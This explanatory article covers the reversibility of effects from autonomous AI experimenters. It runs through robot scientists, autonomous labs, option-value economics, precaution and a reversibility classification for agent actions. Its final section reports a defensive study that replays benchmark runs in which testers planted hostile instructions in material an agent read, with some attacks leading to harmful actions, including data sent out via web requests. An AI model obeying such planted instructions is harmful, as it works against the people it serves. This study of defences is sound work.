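# Autonomous AI experiments in the real world and whether their effects can be undone

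## What autonomous experimentation is and what it means to undo an effect

In autonomous experimentation, an AI system chooses trials and carries them out on something real, such as a laboratory, a computer network, an industrial plant or a group of people, without a human instruction for each step. The system is called an autonomous experimenter, and the person or organisation that runs it, and can limit or stop it, is its operator. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. The practice has since spread through biology, chemistry, materials science and engineering, and language models now choose some of the trials. Experiments change the things they study, so anyone who approves one has to ask how fully someone could undo its effects. Depending on the action, the answer ranges from completely within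 a minute to not at all.

### The experimental loop

An experimenter, human or machine, repeats a loop of proposing a trial, carrying it out, measuring what happened, and revising the picture of the system. For laboratories, King adds a step between the proposal and the trial, which is translating the chosen experiment into a protocol that the instruments can run. A sound idea can become a wrong instruction at this step, and a robot can also receive the right instruction and fail physically. King treats every step in the loop as a possible point of failure.

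In ordinary laboratory automation, machines only execute the experiment. A scientist sets up the sequence beforehand and reads the results afterwards. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the loop as closed only when the computer feeds its results back into its own model and uses that model to design the next experiment. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026), where researchers are assembling an autonomous laboratory, quotes a similar distinction, that robots provide automation while AI provides autonomy "at the level of decision-making".

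A machine that closes the loop on a real system acts on its own mistakes. A wrong command to a physical laboratory can, as King points out, damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, whereas a false sentence from a chatbot does harm mainly if somebody relies on it. Closing the loop also removes the pause between trials, when a person reading the results will sometimes notice an odd number or a pump that sounds wrong, even though nobody planned that check. Without the pause, an error in the machine's model of the system directly affects its choice of the next trial.

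A laboratory experiment usually starts from a fresh sample, but a trial on a power grid or a water network starts from the state the last trial left it in, and people keep using the system during the trial. King argues that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, whereas other parties may in business, politics and cybersecurity. An autonomous experimenter that works on a computer network or on people loses that advantage.

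### Adam, an early case

Adam was a "robot scientist" that a group based mainly at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005 to study yeast. Biologists knew that certain enzymes were at work in yeast but not which genes encoded them. As Sparkes and colleagues describe it, Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to pick out the enzymes with no known gene. It then looked up the genes that encode the same enzymes in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match gave a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme.

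Adam then deduced from the model that adding a particular nutrient should change how well a yeast strain grows if the strain lacks the gene. Robot arms and liquid handlers prepared the cultures for up to 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical run lasted four days. Optical readers measured how cloudy each culture became as a proxy for growth, and statistical analysis showed whether the prediction had held. People only had to supply yeast stocks and consumables.

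Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. The researchers verified three of those conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the published literature. One conclusion was wrong. Adam concluded that the gene YIL033C encoded the enzyme glutaminase, because results from tests with 11 nutrients were consistent with this. But the gene also codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation. Sparkes and colleagues acknowledge that the gene may do both jobs. More trials of the same sort would not have helped, because the model used to design them did not include the other explanation.

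The error did very little harm because its physical effects stayed in plastic plates of yeast, and nobody had to undo anything. An experimenter with a similar blind spot working on a live system would then act on its wrong conclusion.

### How much the human hands over

Humans can delegate experiments to a machine to three degrees. At the lowest, the human sets the goal and the steps, and the machine executes them. At the next, the human sets the goal and the AI chooses the trials, as with Adam, which chose its own hypotheses and trials within a subject that people chose. At the highest, the AI also sets goals. A self-set goal is a goal or sub-goal that the AI chose and no human specified. The operator decides, as part of the design, whether to allow self-set goals and which ones to allow.

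King's finer scale has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2 the system may propose experiments, but people select and approve them. At level 3 the system runs the closed loop by itself, within a question and a set of available actions that humans have specified. At level 4 it formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain, while humans specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. At level 5 it decides which scientific problems are important. The step from level 3 to level 4 seems to matter most for undoing effects. As long as humans specify the available actions, somebody can ask beforehand how each one could be undone. Once the system works out its own programme from a general goal, there may be no complete list of actions to check.

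A single scale can mislead, though. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey of AI agents that change things outside themselves, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that one system may plan novel experiments while a person carries the samples, and another may run an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol. They want reports to state separately who chooses the goal and who converts it into actions. This seems right, because the number of hours a laboratory runs without staff is a poor measure of how much its operator has delegated.

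In the laboratories that journalists and researchers described in 2026, people mostly set the goal and the AI chose the trials. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley mix, bake and scan powders overnight with nobody present. Each result feeds the next experiment, and the work goes roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a rack jams, the line halts and a graduate student gets an alert. In Boston, the company Ginkgo Bioworks had its robots run experiments designed by OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to make a glowing test protein more cheaply. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the model took about an hour per cycle to analyse data and propose new trials, that the project tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, and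 that the cost fell about 40 percent below an earlier benchmark. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* reports the same saving but more than 30,000 experiments in six months, and adds that the company's founders still want humans to supply the questions and constraints. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that researchers in Sweden have updated Adam's successor, Eve, with language models. The system now identifies biological questions for itself within yeast research, while people define the priorities. A chemistry agent that Aspuru-Guzik (2026) presented in November in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* chooses its measurements within limits that humans set. Zhu and Cai, whose survey covers work up to the end of August 2026, judge that such laboratories show autonomous experimentation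 is feasible within bounds, but do not yet show that it is reliable when left unattended in open settings.

Two episodes from the same laboratories support that caution. When the team gave GPT-5 new ingredients, it added so many that the recipe called for a negative volume of water. Ginkgo's technicians spotted the problem and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. The A-Lab's error reached publication. Its 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials, but outside researchers questioned whether they were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed in January 2026. The correction fixed the article but could not reach everyone who had already read and relied on the original.

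### Restoration, compensation and irreversibility

Restoration means returning the affected system to its recorded earlier state. For example, if someone edits a file and then replaces it with a copy saved before the edit, the file matches the original exactly.

Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. A shop that charges a customer twice can refund the second payment. The customer still went without the money for a few days, and the account now shows an extra charge and a refund, but most people would call the matter settled.

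An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect or adequately compensate for it by any available means. For example, once someone has read a letter that discloses a confidence, the sender can write again to apologise but cannot make the reader forget it.

If *w* is the state of the world and *a*(*w*) is the state after action *a*, restoration requires a further action *r* such that *r*(*a*(*w*)) = *w*. Compensation requires only an action *c* such that *c*(*a*(*w*)) is acceptable, though different from *w*. Similarly, *Revisable by Design* (2026), which presents a theory of how language-model agents can adapt during a task, calls an action compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. It calls an action irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive".

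What counts as "acceptable" or "prohibitive" in those definitions depends on whose interests are considered. In *Revisable by Design* the standard is the agent's new specification, in effect what the task now requires. That works for a private task but less well when the effects fall on other people. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from whoever delegates the work, because affected people can bear the consequences without having authorised anything. For example, the customer as well as the shop has a say in whether a refund was enough.

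Whether an effect can be undone also depends on what is available to undo it. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists, but the same command may be irreversible if there is none, so the name of an action isn't enough to classify it.

*Revisable by Design* also separates what an agent has learned from what it has changed in the world. Restoration is attractive for experiments because the operator can remove the effect and keep the knowledge. The theory leaves elapsed time out of the agent's state, on the grounds that time already spent has no bearing on whether to roll back. That is reasonable for a decision about software, but people who use a live service care how long a disruption lasts. If a trial cuts off a street's water for an hour, restoring the old settings may return the pipes to exactly their earlier state, but the residents have still spent an hour without water.

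### When restoration is possible

Restoration in the full sense needs three conditions to hold together:

- someone recorded the earlier state;
- someone has both the authority and the means to write it back;
- nobody outside has acted on the change in the meantime.

A missing record is a familiar reason that an undo fails, but the other two conditions are easier to miss. A saved copy doesn't help an agent whose account cannot write to the folder, or an operator who needs another company's permission. The undo must also avoid doing new damage to outsiders. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), describes a file that someone could recover from a saved copy, but only by erasing a colleague's later work.

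This last condition also tends to become harder to meet as time passes. A shop that corrects a wrong price within a minute has probably restored its earlier position. Once a hundred customers have ordered at that price, correcting it no longer restores that position, and the shop can only compensate for the mistake. An operator may be able to notice mistakes sooner, but it can rarely control how quickly other people respond to them.

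All three conditions are harder to meet in physical systems. Zhu and Cai observe that reverting a software snapshot has "no general physical analogue". A control system may have a perfect record of a valve's position but no record of the sediment that a surge of water shook loose from the pipe. Putting the valve back restores the setting, but the water may still run brown for the rest of the day.

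### Reversibility is not severity

How fully someone can undo an effect is separate from how bad the effect is. An engineer may fully restore a hospital's power after ten minutes, but a patient on a ventilator may have died during the outage. A sender can't take back a "thanks, got it" email once the recipient has read it, but the email is harmless.

If the affected system includes the patient, the power cut was irreversible, because the death was. But whoever labels actions in advance usually has to label the direct effect, on the grid or the file or the valve, because nobody can trace every later consequence. The label "reversible" then covers only that direct effect, so someone has to assess severity separately. *Can You Undo It?* likewise argues that its classes do not replace limits based on severity or authorisation, because even an action that someone can compensate for may cause serious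 harm first.

### The water-network agent

In an invented example, a town's water utility lets an AI agent tune its network. The utility, as the operator, sets the goal of reducing leakage and pumping costs while keeping enough pressure at every tap. The agent chooses the trials. It might lower the night-time pressure in one district, compare the flow into that district with the flow on earlier nights, revise its estimate of the leaks and decide what to try next.

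The agent takes 200 actions a day, or about one every seven minutes. Of these, 190 are changes to pump speeds, valve positions and similar settings, which the utility can restore. Another 8 are hard to recover from, such as draining a reservoir, because refilling it takes a great deal of water and perhaps days. The remaining 2 are irreversible, such as sending a notice to customers or discharging water to a river.

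The utility can restore 95 percent of what the agent does, but the other 5 percent accumulates over a campaign, which is a series of experiments that the operator approves together under one set of limits. In thirty days the agent takes 6,000 actions, of which 240 are hard to recover from and 60 are irreversible.

The split also doesn't show which actions are dangerous. A notice about the utility's new office hours is irreversible but harmless. A pressure change is among the 190 restorable actions, yet it could leave firefighters with a dry hydrant during the few minutes when they need it. Restorable actions can also do harm in combination. Zhu and Cai warn that a sequence of individually permitted steps may produce a result that is not permitted. Forty small valve changes, for example, could together empty a reservoir that the utility would never have let the agent drain in one step.

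## Deciding whether the experiment should run at all

Suppose the water-network agent proposes to change the pressure in every district at once. Before the utility plans how to supervise the trial, it has to decide whether the trial is worth running. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. That can mislead here, because restoring the original pressure won't repair a pipe that has burst.

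### The value of finding out first

Economists described the problem in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied choices such as whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much the land is worth unspoiled. An owner who waits can still build next year, but can't undo building. If the land's worth may become clearer later, building now gives up something of value that the usual cost-benefit calculation leaves out: the chance to decide after learning more. The value of that chance is the option value, which economists often call "quasi-option value" because "option value" already had another meaning in their field.

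Suppose the pressure change in the water network has a 0.6 probability of gaining 10, through lower leakage and pumping costs, and a 0.4 probability of bursting old pipes, for a loss of 12. The utility could instead run a pilot in one district, which costs 1 and reveals whether the pipes can take the new pressure.

| What the utility does | Sum | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the whole network now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
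| Runs the pilot and goes ahead only if the pipes hold | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5 |
| Runs the pilot and goes ahead whatever happens | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 − 1 | 0.2 |

An analyst who forgets that the utility will learn from the pilot will value waiting at 0.2 instead of 5 and recommend acting now. The difference, 4.8, is the option value, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it.

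The 4.8 is also 0.4 × 12, the expected loss the utility avoids because it can still call the change off. More generally, let the gain be *G* with probability *p*, the loss be *L* with probability 1 − *p*, and the pilot cost be *c*. Waiting with learning is worth *pG* − *c*. If the expected gain from the change exceeds the expected loss, waiting without learning is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*L*, which does not depend on the pilot cost.

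Fisher and Hanemann describe the option value as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice. If the analyst subtracts this tax of 4.8 from the value of acting now, that value falls from 1.2 to −3.6, which is below even the mistaken figure of 0.2 for waiting. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, instead subtracts the value of the best immediate choice from the value of waiting, which here gives 5 − 1.2 = 3.8. This is what the utility gains by choosing the pilot over acting at once, so it is also the most the utility should pay for the pilot. Both definitions lead to the same decision, but anyone comparing published option values needs to check which one the analyst used.

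A positive option value doesn't always mean that waiting is best. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct the economist Myrick Freeman, who they think had confused the option value with the whole net benefit of holding back. If the chance of burst pipes were only 5 percent, acting now would be worth 8.9 and the pilot 8.5, because the option value, though still positive at 0.6, would be less than the cost of the pilot. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the matching rule for business investment, which is to invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected benefit of waiting.

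Counting the value of learning can also justify an experiment that would otherwise be dropped. At even odds, the network-wide change alone is worth −1, but the option to run the pilot first raises the proposal's value to 4.

Few people have measured option value, so it's hard to say how much it matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. It also describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. On average, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of what respondents would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people. An operator probably can't assume that option value is small, or that it will outweigh a bad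 estimate of the gains and losses.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

In the example, the pilot is always right. If it is right only 80 percent of the time, whether the pipes are sound or weak, waiting is worth about 2.8. Below about 65 percent, the utility would do better to act now. If the pilot is no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 0.2, the same value an analyst who ignores learning would calculate. A pilot could easily be this uninformative. For example, the utility might choose a district with new plastic pipes because a failure there would be less embarrassing, and so learn almost nothing about the old iron ones.

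Delay can also do irreversible damage. If the town is in a drought and the leaks are draining an aquifer that won't recover, the town loses more of that water each month the utility spends on the pilot. In the example, the case for waiting disappears once the loss from delay exceeds 3.8. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where society can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions, but can't easily reverse the warming either. A correct analysis has to count the irreversible losses from both acting and waiting.

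The result can reverse when only the irreversible trial can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and credit Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, with showing that it changes the conclusion. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If only the network-wide change would show whether the pipes hold, the utility learns nothing by waiting, and acting now is the better choice, at 1.2.

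Dependent learning can even justify a trial that is expected to lose money on its own. For example, a neighbouring town might have identical pipes, with even odds that the pipes in both towns are sound. The first town's trial has an expected value of −1, but the second town can wait and go ahead only if the first trial succeeds, which gives it an expected gain of 5. Together the two towns expect to gain 4. The first town's residents may reasonably ask why they should bear the risk of burst pipes.

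Much then depends on whether the operator needs the irreversible trial to learn, and how large a trial it needs. Fisher and Hanemann argue that it often doesn't need one, because research can usually settle doubts about environmental damage separately. The utility could dig up a few lengths of pipe and test them, for example. If some irreversible action is unavoidable, the best amount depends on how the information arrives. Freeman assumed that any development yields the full answer, which favours a very small trial. If the information comes more gradually, Fisher and Hanemann point out, something between a token trial and the full project may be best.

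The one-district pilot is also a small case of dependent learning, because it may burst that district's pipes. Its cost of 1 must therefore include the expected damage as well as the staff time.

All these calculations treat the choice as all or nothing. The results are less clear-cut when the question is how far to go, such as how much to raise the pressure. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that uncertainty and learning still favour holding back in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

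### Harm that money does not measure

An option value puts irreversible loss on the same scale as every other cost. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that this captures only part of what people mean by "irreversible". In one sense every loss is irreversible, since someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein therefore identifies two narrower meanings. One is the economists' concern with flexibility, which justifies paying a premium to keep choices open. The other concerns losses that are different in kind, such as the extinction of a species. People can feel that money is the wrong measure of such a loss without thinking a species infinitely valuable.

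A discharge that kills the last mussels in the town's river would be such a loss. The utility could still put a price on it, and Sunstein notes that people pay to avoid irreversible losses. But the price would leave out something the town ought to discuss. Sunstein says this second meaning doesn't suggest any particular policy, so it gives an operator a reason to involve other people in the decision but no formula for making it.

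Catastrophic harms need separate treatment because irreversible harms can be trivial. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. When the worst case is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports such precautions partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and because politicians may delay without good cause when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. A utility manager whose savings show up this quarter is similarly tempted to delay precautions.

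Keeping an option open sometimes requires acting before you know whether you will need it. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and suggests that acting first may suit climate change, because a government that waits may lose the chance to prevent the damage. Similarly, a utility might fit extra shut-off valves before it knows whether it will need them.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

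Many environmental agreements contain some form of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In the best-known objection, Sunstein argues that because there are risks on every side, trying to be precautionary about everything forbids every possible step, "including no step at all". In the water network, for example, the new pressure might burst pipes, but the old pressure wastes water and may be wearing out the same pipes. A rule against any choice that might cause irreversible harm would prohibit both changing the pressure and leaving it alone.

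The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, replies in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. Its example is saving energy instead of drilling offshore wells, which it presents as a choice between no appreciable risk and catastrophic risk. That answers the objection where such a safe alternative exists, but many operators will not have one. The hardest case is an experiment that could prevent serious harm, because refusing it leaves the harm in place.

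Another reply is that governments have written a weaker version of the principle than the one being criticized. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which Sunstein quotes, says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and it doesn't forbid an activity merely because its effects are uncertain.

Sunstein's narrower principles are also a reply to the objection, and the most useful one for an operator. They apply where the harm is irreversible or catastrophic, and they limit how much to give up to keep options open. The objection seems to defeat a blanket ban on risky experiments, but it doesn't defeat a rule that counts the loss of option value from any step that closes off choices, as long as the operator applies the same rule to doing nothing.

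### Small risks over many actions

So far the utility has been judging one experiment. Its agent, however, takes two irreversible actions a day, or 730 a year. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, such as a notice that wrongly tells customers their water is safe to drink. A manager who looked at any one of them would probably approve it. The chance that all 730 go right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 730 times, or about 48 percent. So the chance of at least one serious error in a year is:

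1 − 0.999^730 ≈ 0.52

Approving the work one campaign at a time can hide the yearly risk. A thirty-day campaign has 60 irreversible actions and about a 6 percent chance of a serious error, which may look acceptable at each approval. To keep the yearly chance to 5 percent, the utility would have to cut the error rate to about 1 in 14,000 actions, or allow only about one irreversible action a week.

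The 52 percent assumes that the error rate stays constant and that errors are independent, so one error doesn't make another more or less likely. Neither assumption is very realistic for an AI system that makes all its choices with the same model. If the agent misunderstands how the river behaves at low flow, for example, it may get every discharge wrong during a dry month. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing would spoil all 730 actions or none of them. The chance of any error in the year would then be only 0.1 percent, though the average would still be 0.73 errors a year. Shared flaws make years with errors rarer but much worse, which matters if the utility could cope with one wrong notice but not with hundreds. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one can't exceed 73 percent, the sum of the separate risks.

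The utility also needs a basis for the figure of 1 in 1,000. If it relied only on the agent's record, and errors were independent, it would need about 3,000 irreversible actions without a serious error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was no higher than that. At two actions a day, this would take over four years, and by then the utility would already have taken most of the risk it wanted to measure.

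### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a general form of this problem in 1980. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the conditions for knowing about a technology's harms tend to conflict with the conditions for controlling them. Early on, people can still change the technology but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

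A water utility can easily switch off an agent that controls its pumps and valves in the first month, because the engineers who used to set the pumps still work there. But nobody has yet seen how the agent behaves in a dry summer. After five years the utility has seen several dry summers, but the engineers may have retired and the maintenance crews may plan their week around the agent's schedule. The utility might then be unable to operate without the agent, even if it could undo every valve change the agent had made.

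Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for the option-value argument, which works best when someone can learn before committing. If the important facts emerge only from use, waiting brings little. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) describes two responses. One is to anticipate more, with better forecasts and earlier ethical review. That helps, but surprises remain, and forecasters may spend their effort on thrilling but unlikely scenarios. The other, which Collingridge favoured, is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and keep the ability to change course. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's work. This is unfortunate for operators, because the part of his work they can use is about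 staying flexible.

### Conditions for a responsible experiment

Introducing a technology gradually still makes the public the subjects of an experiment. Van de Poel adapts four principles of medical ethics to technologies whose risks nobody can yet list, and derives sixteen conditions for such experiments.

| Principle | van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. A flexible set-up that avoids lock-in<br>7. No undermining of resilience |
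| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Informed subjects<br>11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies<br>12. Influence for subjects over the experiment, including stopping it<br>13. Freedom for subjects to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable subjects<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversibility of harm or, if impossible, compensation |

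Several conditions match the economics. Under condition 1, the utility should test pipes in a yard before it tests them under a street. Condition 5 favours a small trial when a trial is necessary. Under condition 15, the residents of the first town in the two-town example should share in what the second town gains.

The conditions on autonomy are harder to meet. A patient can leave a drug trial, but a household can't withdraw from an experiment on the water pressure in its street except by moving house. Van de Poel doubts that individual consent can work for collective risks, partly because any one person could veto an experiment, however much it would benefit everyone else. He replaces it with approval by a democratic body, and his conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness are meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people. For the water network, that might mean a town council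 vote and a way for residents to get a trial halted.

An autonomous experimenter creates a difficulty that van de Poel didn't consider. The council would normally want to know what it is approving, but the agent hasn't yet chosen most of its trials. The utility can tell residents the goal, the limits and the worst result that the limits allow, but not what will happen on a particular day. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where employees are the subjects, and some of them may find it as hard to withdraw as the householders do.

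van de Poel doesn't intend the list as a checklist to complete. Each condition is an obligation that holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and people should revise the conditions as they gain experience. This matters most for condition 16, which an irreversible action fails outright if its effect is harmful. The utility would then need a reason strong enough to override it, such as a discharge that prevents a dam from failing. A saving on pumping costs would hardly qualify.

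## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Even after a council has approved the campaign's goal and limits, the utility must decide which actions the water agent may take without asking. It needs a label for each action before the agent starts. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every action the system can take.
2. State what each action affects, including people outside the organisation.
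3. Name the recovery route and who can use it.
4. Assign a class according to the worst effect.
5. Treat anything unlisted or unknown as irreversible.

The first step, identifying which actions are destructive, is difficult. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how AI agents get approval for destructive actions, compared a program's inventory of tools in 40 software repositories with a list compiled by two coders. The full list contained 319 destructive tools. The program missed 131 of them and listed another 134 without flagging them as destructive, so an operator who relied on it would have overlooked five of every six.

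The third step is to identify who can use the recovery route, because that affects how long a mistake lasts. A mistake may last a minute if the agent can restore a setting itself, or all night if an engineer has to drive out to a valve.

The last step will sometimes make the agent ask about a harmless action. The delay is short, but wrongly assuming that an action is reversible can cause permanent damage.

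### The five Reversibility Classes

For the fourth step, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi proposed five classes in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Someone recorded the earlier state, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
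| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

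An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one. A person may authorise an R4 action, but the agent may not take it on its own. The classes cover only actions that work as intended, so the operator has to consider malfunctions separately.

An operator can lower an action's class by recording a reason, unless the action discloses information. Saving the earlier state first can also lower some actions to R1, but if the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

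The scheme is least clear on disclosure. Sending a message to outsiders is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. But if a change triggers a notification only as a side effect, the action takes the class of the change itself. Waghmare and Sufi accept that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

### Ten of the water agent's actions

The utility might classify ten of its agent's actions as follows.

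| Action | What it affects | Recovery route and who can use it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a flow meter | Nothing | None needed | R0 |
| Change a pump's speed within its usual range | Flow in one district | The agent restores the logged speed | R1 |
| Move a pressure valve within its usual range | Pressure in one district | The agent restores the logged position | R1 |
| Edit tomorrow's pumping schedule | An internal file | The agent restores the saved copy | R1 |
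| Book a repair crew | A contractor's diary | The agent cancels for a fixed fee | R2 |
| Run a pump above its usual range | Old pipes, which may burst | Crews repair the pipes | R3 |
| Close a valve that opens only by hand | Supply to several streets | A crew visits the valve | R3 |
| Drain a reservoir | Stored water | Engineers refill it over several days | R3 |
| Send a notice to customers | What customers know and do | None | R4 |
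| Discharge water to the river | River life downstream | None | R4 |

The daily count of 200 actions leaves out meter readings, which change nothing, and crew bookings, which are rare.

The two R1 labels for pumps and valves differ from the published scheme, which puts changes to physical states in R3. If the utility followed that default, all 200 daily actions would need approval. The utility can instead lower the class and record its reason, which is that the agent logs the old setting, can restore it, and stays within a range that residents experience every day. This reason doesn't apply to settings outside that range.

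### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI models find and call outside software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Most of the tools only read data, but more than half of the 203 that change something are in R4. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. They describe tools in a catalogue, so they don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

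MCP tools can also carry hints from their developers. The standard's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If the developer leaves a hint blank, the riskier answer is assumed. A filled-in hint is only the developer's claim, however, and a server can label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files.

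Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes to compare them with their own labels. Tools marked read-only became R0, and other tools marked as dealing with outside parties became R4. The rest became R3 if marked destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools they could compare, 118 had a hint-based class that differed from the label. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. The lower ones are more worrying, because they include ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry but marked read-only in their hints.

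Some mismatch was inevitable, because the hints can't express compensation. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) likewise found, in a census of 98,291 MCP tools, that developers often fill in the hints but the hints are too coarse for planning a recovery. If an operator required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41. Nobody has established which labels are right for those tools.

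Sufi then reviewed 150 tools from the registry and rated 148 of them, leaving out two for lack of evidence. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six lower. Of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, 58 kept their class, compared with only 17 of the 80 in between. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept its class. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowered the overall agreement. Weighting the results by the number of tools in each class gives agreement of about 74 percent for the whole registry.

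Neither figure measures how often the labels are right, or how often two people working separately would choose the same ones. Sufi co-wrote the paper, saw an AI system's suggestions while rating, and approved 139 of the 148 ratings in batches from those suggestions. The disagreements may partly reflect how cautious the AI's suggestions were. A single reviewer working this way can still find particular mistakes and unclear definitions.

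The review suggests that the utility should check its R1 labels first, and more carefully than its R4 labels. An R1 label lets the agent act without asking, and it depends on assumptions about who is watching and who can carry out the recovery. A mistaken R4 label only leads to an unnecessary question.

### What the classes would have paused

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see how the classes would work as a policy. The runs showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, handling simulated office work, banking, travel and customer service. Testers had planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 were benign. The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the result to a particular action in 29 of those.

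They compared several policies, including a simple one that pauses before any action that changes something and another that pauses only before the most severe actions. The "session guard" pauses before any action rated R2 or higher. It also reclassifies an action as R4 if the agent has already read data and the action could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Policy | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in benign runs |
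|---|---|---|
| Pause before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard catches 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule and pauses nine more benign ones. All 11 extra catches depend on treating web reading as a possible disclosure, because fetching a page sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry information out. If the policy treats fetching a page as ordinary reading, the guard catches no more harmful actions than the simple rule.

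The increase in benign pauses was also uneven across tasks. All 11 extra catches came from workplace-chat tasks, where benign pauses rose 38 percent, from 34 to 47. Other office tasks had four fewer pauses, which partly offset that increase in the total.

Whether to treat web reading as a disclosure probably depends on what private data the agent holds. The water agent might hold customers' addresses and also fetch weather forecasts. The utility could put the forecast service on the approved list and treat visits to other websites as possible disclosures. The stricter rule would have little benefit for an agent with no private data.

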